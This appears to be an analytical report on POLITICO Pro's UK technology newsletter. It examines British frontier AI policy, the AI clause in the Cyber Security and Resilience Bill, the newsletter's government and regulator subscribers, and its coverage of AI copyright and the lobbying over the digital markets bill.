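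Lawyers disagreed with him about copyright. John Buyers of the law firm CMS told Breese that Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". A developer needs permission to train on other people's work, but one who trains without it is likely to face a civil claim from the owners rather than a state ban. Gregor Schmid of Taylor Wessing pointed out that British courts have not ruled on the central question. In the closest case, the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI but dropped its claim about training because there was no evidence that the training had taken place in Britain.

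The practical argument also has problems, because a data centre shortage that the government is trying to end is a weak substitute for a ban. Narayan put Britain's capacity at about 1.4 gigawatts, while DSIT had estimated 1.6 gigawatts in autumn 2024. Official projections for 2030 range from 3.3 to 6.3 gigawatts. Narayan told the same audience that he would like capacity to grow so that Britain could have some AI capability of its own.

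Even if both his points had been right, they would not have answered the case for the bill. Labour had promised to regulate companies that mostly train their models in the United States. People in Britain use those models, and criminals can use them to attack Britain, wherever the data centres are. Parliament's rules on what developers can build in Britain make little difference to that.

POLITICO's main contribution here was hosting the event where Narayan made a striking claim. Another outlet asked lawyers whether the claim was true, though POLITICO's London team may have done the same for subscribers.

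Narayan was still playing down the need for alarm on 1 October, when he complained of too much "doomerism" in Westminster and called for a middle way between that and "boomerism", according to PoliticsHome's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026). But on 12 October he promised to "legislate wherever necessary" in a speech at Imperial College London, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026). In a written statement to Parliament the same day, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), he said the government could not rely solely on AI companies to assess the risks of their own products.

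The change was less sudden than it looks. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) had reported on 4 September that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threatened national security. So Narayan may have had a narrower law in mind when he dismissed a general one at the Politico Pub.

### The clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

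In his October statement, Narayan said the government was considering how to use the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill against new threats from AI. The bill updates the 2018 security rules for essential services and had been in Parliament since the previous session. Using it would be much quicker than starting again with an AI bill.

The government tabled its amendment on 19 October, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Its stated purpose was to help the government understand how cyber incidents involving AI happen and prevent them from recurring. Ministers would set the details later in secondary legislation, rules they make under an existing Act, after consulting industry.

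Smith, who opposes the clause, described much broader powers in an article for UnHerd. On her reading, the government could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run their own tests, and sanction those that refused. It could bring a developer under the bill by treating it as a critical supplier to an energy company or data centre that uses its model.

These descriptions differ in emphasis but do not contradict each other, because a government can take wide powers and say it wants them for a narrow purpose. How it uses them will depend largely on the secondary legislation.

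Smith also objected that ministers had introduced the clause so late that Parliament would have about one day to examine it, and that more regulation could make Britain wait longer for the foreign models it depends on. She cited research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. Her complaint about scrutiny is strong, because Labour had promised a public consultation on frontier AI in 2024 and never held it. The delay figures are harder to use against the clause, because the British delays happened without any frontier AI law.

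The clause would do part of what the promised bill was meant to do, by giving British ministers their first power to compel frontier AI companies to submit to tests. But the original bill would have applied to companies because their models were powerful, whereas the clause, as Smith describes it, would apply because an essential service in Britain depends on the model. That normally happens after release. The clause would probably not have applied to Mythos 5.1, since Anthropic first gave that model only to American organisations. Requiring tests of every frontier model before release would still take another law or a very broad reading of this one.

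The bill was nearly through Parliament by late November. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) described it four days later as still progressing.

There is still no frontier AI bill. The government's plan to give the institute legal powers would serve the other purpose of the 2024 promise, but Khan (2026) wrote in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* on 1 December that Labour was refusing to commit to new AI laws. Burnham had just confirmed a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions in which the attackers had probably used AI. He offered four principles instead of laws: human control, transparency, independent verification, and getting the most benefit from AI while reducing its risks. Independent verification is close to what the bill would have required, but as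 a principle it is not binding on companies.

Burnham has put more of his effort into an international agreement. POLITICO reported in September that he would use Britain's G20 presidency to act as an honest broker for one (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). He told MPs on 30 November that he wanted the deal in 2027, The Straits Times reported. An agreement could give a British law something to put into effect, or give ministers a reason to wait another year.

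## Who uses the newsletter, and how does it report on the lobbyists among its readers?

Every MP and member of an MP's staff can receive the newsletter at no extra cost under a corporate licence for POLITICO Pro's British newsletters, according to w4mp's *POLITICO PRO UK* (2026), a notice on a website for people who work for MPs. The notice invites them to join "hundreds of your colleagues", but that is advertising, and the figure could include people who only read about energy or trade.

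Government departments and regulators also buy access, and many of their contracts have public notices. These contracts cover all of POLITICO Pro or a selection of its policy areas. They show which organisations might have access to the technology newsletter, but not whether anyone there reads it.

The Department for Business & Trade's *Politico Pro* (2025) records a subscription from 15 September 2025 to 1 September 2027 for £29,287 before VAT, awarded without competition. Six weeks after it began, the ministry started a second subscription, for "selected EU and UK legislative areas", at €26,794 before VAT (*Politico Pro Subscription Renewal DBT*, 2025). An earlier two-year contract, listed at £30,346, was for news of global trade policy (Contracts Finder, 2023). Some of the ministry's readers therefore probably have little interest in AI.

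DSIT's contract is more relevant. DSIT and the energy department shared a 24-month subscription worth £69,355, according to BidSonar's *Politico Daily News Service Contract* (2026), a copy of the official notice on a site that tracks public contracts. The subscription was renewed to support communications work, so its users probably included press officers, who would also have been answering POLITICO's questions. The two ministries spent far more on the Financial Times, £210,291 for one year, according to the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Supply of Joint Financial Times Licence* (2025).

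The DSIT notice appeared in June 2026, the month before Burnham abolished the ministry. Stotles' *POLITICO*, a list of the publisher's public contracts, does not name the Cabinet Office, which took over AI policy, as a buyer. Officials who moved there may have kept their access under the old contract.

Two regulators that the newsletter covers are also POLITICO customers. The Competition and Markets Authority's *POLITICO Pro Essential Package* (2026) describes a subscription to give its case teams political and regulatory intelligence for "internal research and casework". The authority also pays for PaRR, a specialist news service on competition law. Ofcom has a POLITICO subscription too, according to BidSonar's *Politico SPRL*. Neither regulator's entry gives a price. The Financial Conduct Authority's contract is worth €98,215, but Stotles' *American political newspaper* shows that the regulator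 wanted news of financial regulation, mainly in the EU.

Companies and lobbying firms don't have to publish what they buy, so there is less direct evidence about them. POLITICO clearly wants them as customers. On its sales page for existing American subscribers, *Effectively Track Policy Across the U.S., EU, and UK*, it offers custom alerts and directories of policymakers, and promises to help a team "anticipate impact, not react to it".

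Campaigners use POLITICO's reporting too. Connected by Data, which wants the public to have more say over data and AI, linked to several POLITICO articles in the November 2023 edition of its *Data Policy Digest*. Its July 2024 account of the missing AI bill relied partly on POLITICO, which had reported that the bill was removed from the King's Speech at the last minute and that private briefings suggested any law would be narrow and aimed at future models. The digest also credits POLITICO with the news that a Labour official would become DSIT's link inside No. 10. It does not mention the newsletter by name, so the information may have come from POLITICO's free site.

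Other organisations collect POLITICO's coverage of themselves, as OpenUK does with the two public editions. The Centre for European Reform, a think tank, has a page for a POLITICO article that quotes one of its experts.

This is evidence that people have access to POLITICO's work and use it, but it doesn't show that the newsletter changed any minister's or regulator's decision.

### AI training and copyright

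The edition of 10 November 2023 led with an open statement from groups that wanted easier access to data for training AI. They warned that Britain could become "uncompetitive in AI markets" unless it clarified its copyright rules. The dispute was over text and data mining, in which software copies and analyses large amounts of material. The Intellectual Property Office, the government's copyright agency, had suggested a copyright exception for such mining in June 2022, but withdrew it after an outcry from the creative industries. It then brought the two sides together to write a voluntary code of practice, but those talks had stalled.

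The groups wanted the code to confirm that anyone could analyse publicly available data without a licence. They argued that mining copyrighted work was often legal even without a new exception. But Dan Conway, the chief executive of the Publishers Association, had told a House of Lords committee that week that copyright laws "are being broken on a massive scale". He blamed the stalled talks on technology companies that would not acknowledge that copyright applied.

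A voluntary code could not settle this dispute because the two sides disagreed about what the law already required, which only the courts or Parliament could decide. The dispute later helped to delay the frontier AI bill.

Clarke and Bristow took both sides' arguments from the public statement and the public committee hearing, so readers could check them. They also listed the statement's signatories. These included a software trade body representing Microsoft and IBM, Creative Commons, Wikimedia UK, and the IP Federation, whose members include the drug company AstraZeneca. The preview at the top of the edition described them all as "tech firms", which was too narrow.

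The signatories, citing the declaration from the Bletchley summit, had claimed that AI models need as much data as possible to work safely. Clarke and Bristow were openly suspicious of this argument. Under the label "That's a new one", they wrote that the groups were apparently "latching onto" Sunak's interest in AI safety. The reporters did not ask an independent lawyer which side was right about the existing law, and the item includes no response from the government.

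### The digital markets bill

Further down, the same edition covered what Clarke and Bristow called "the biggest tech lobbying battle of the year". The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Bill would let the CMA set rules for the largest technology companies, which were fighting over how they could appeal against its decisions.

Under the draft bill, a company could ask for judicial review, in which a court checks whether the regulator acted lawfully and followed the right process. The largest companies wanted appeals "on the merits", which would let them argue that the decision itself was wrong. Matthew Sinclair of the CCIA, a lobby group for large technology companies, told the newsletter's readers that without such appeals the process would be less transparent and often slower. Smaller competitors, the CMA and government ministers had argued for judicial review because they feared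 the largest companies would otherwise tie up decisions in court for years.

The reporters quoted only Sinclair in this item. They summarised the other side fairly but named none of its supporters, although they were speaking publicly. The Digital Competition Expert Panel (2023), which had first recommended the new rules, had written to Sunak three weeks earlier to object to proposed changes. The consumer group Which? and several companies also wrote to him, arguing in *Letter to Prime Minister Regarding the Digital Markets Unit* that weakening the appeals standard would cause "lengthy periods of satellite litigation" and leave British competitors at a disadvantage.

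Clarke and Bristow also reported that Sunak's policy unit was examining changes and would announce a decision imminently. They gave no source, but events supported the report. On 15 November, five days after the edition, the government proposed keeping judicial review for every decision except fines, according to UKPOL's *Changes to Digital Markets Bill introduced to ensure fairer competition* (2023), a copy of the official press release. Companies would be able to appeal against fines on the merits, which the industry had "lobbied hard to get", as Krupa (2023) wrote in *Big Tech sees UK digital competition law changes*.

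POLITICO's free site covered the outcome under the headline "Rishi Sunak performs delicate balancing act in Big Tech lobbying battle". Connected by Data summarised the story as the government "caving in to some but not all of big tech's asks". The headline is reasonable, since the companies gained a stronger right to challenge fines but not what they most wanted, the right to have a court reconsider the CMA's decisions about how they run their businesses.

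They may also have gained something less visible. Lord Faulks later told the House of Lords that the government had changed a word in the bill at a late stage in the Commons, so that the CMA's interventions would have to be "proportionate" rather than "appropriate". In the speech, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Bill*, Faulks described "heavy lobbying" by large technology companies over appeals. He accepted that the new word might be harmless, but wanted to know why ministers had chosen it.

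A week after the government's announcement, POLITICO published *How Big Tech learned to love Britain's libertarians* (2023) on its free site. The article described an alliance between the companies and free-market think tanks, which were helping them make their case. Zach Meyers of the Centre for European Reform called the alliance "very pragmatic and opportunistic" and did not think it was a meeting of minds.

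Some think tanks were campaigning on the same issue. The Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market group, had scheduled an event for 27 November on whether the bill threatened the economy. Another think tank published proposals in *How to amend the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Bill*, which presented government policy as more hostile to technology companies than many people realised. This does not show that the companies paid for the work. Free-market groups often oppose new regulation anyway, which may be why Meyers thought the companies had "found an opening".

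POLITICO kept reporting on lobbying of the CMA after Labour took office. When the government removed the regulator's chair, Marcus Bokkerink, in January 2025, the Chamber of Progress told POLITICO that ministers were clearly signalling support for "less over-enforcement". William Cullerne Bown, who quotes the remark in *Into the kill zone*, notes that the group's backers include Amazon, Meta, Apple and Google.

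### Sponsors, sources and job moves

Instagram sponsored the November 2023 edition, with messages in the middle and at the end promoting the app's safety tools for teenagers. In between, Clarke and Bristow reported that Mark Zuckerberg, head of Instagram's owner Meta, had repeatedly dismissed warnings from senior staff to do more about child safety. The information came from documents in an American lawsuit, and the item linked to a Telegraph story about them.

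Despite the sponsorship, the edition ran an item that undermined the sponsor's message. The item was short and based on another newspaper's work, though, and one edition can't show how POLITICO treats sponsors in general. The edition clearly labelled both messages as coming from Instagram, so a reader was unlikely to mistake them for reporting.

The newsletter's relationship with its subscribers is harder to judge, because it reports on many of them and uses them as sources. The reporters ask readers for tips. They wrote about the CMA's powers in 2023, and by 2026 the CMA was paying for POLITICO Pro. The February 2024 edition listed vacancies in government and in corporate lobbying, which suggests that readers move between the two. It isn't clear whether employers paid for the listings.

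A publication can sell to lobbyists and officials without favouring either. Its customers often want opposite things, and a company trying to predict what the Competition and Markets Authority will do needs accurate reporting as much as the regulator does. A more likely problem than favouritism is that the reporters hear mostly from organisations that pay staff to follow policy.

The November edition has some signs of this. The two outsiders quoted in its item on Ofcom's online safety guidance were Andy Yen, the head of the encrypted email company Proton, and Ian Stevenson, who chairs a trade body for companies selling online safety technology. Yen welcomed Ofcom's decision not to require companies to scan encrypted messages. Stevenson thought the proposals were unambitious for smaller platforms. Both had a commercial interest in the rules. Clarke and Bristow pointed out Stevenson's interest,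 but described Yen only as Proton's founder and chief executive. They didn't quote a children's charity or a privacy campaigner.

POLITICO describes itself as nonpartisan, which mainly means that it does not favour a political party. A newsletter could treat Labour and the Conservatives equally and still be too sympathetic to the companies that pay for it. The Pro sales page advertises exclusive reporting and expert analysis but does not explain how POLITICO keeps its journalism separate from its sales. The safeguards visible in the November edition are the labels on the sponsor's messages and the published correction to the Ofcom item.

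In December 2024 Manancourt left POLITICO for Milltown Partners, a policy and communications firm. Such firms value people who know how reporters and officials work, and a journalist who hopes to join one has a reason not to offend its clients. There is no evidence that this affected Manancourt's reporting. He criticised the government's reluctance to regulate AI in the February 2024 edition, and before moving to London he exposed data security failures at Amazon. Roush says that work contributed to a €746 million fine against the company in 2021, but does not explain how.
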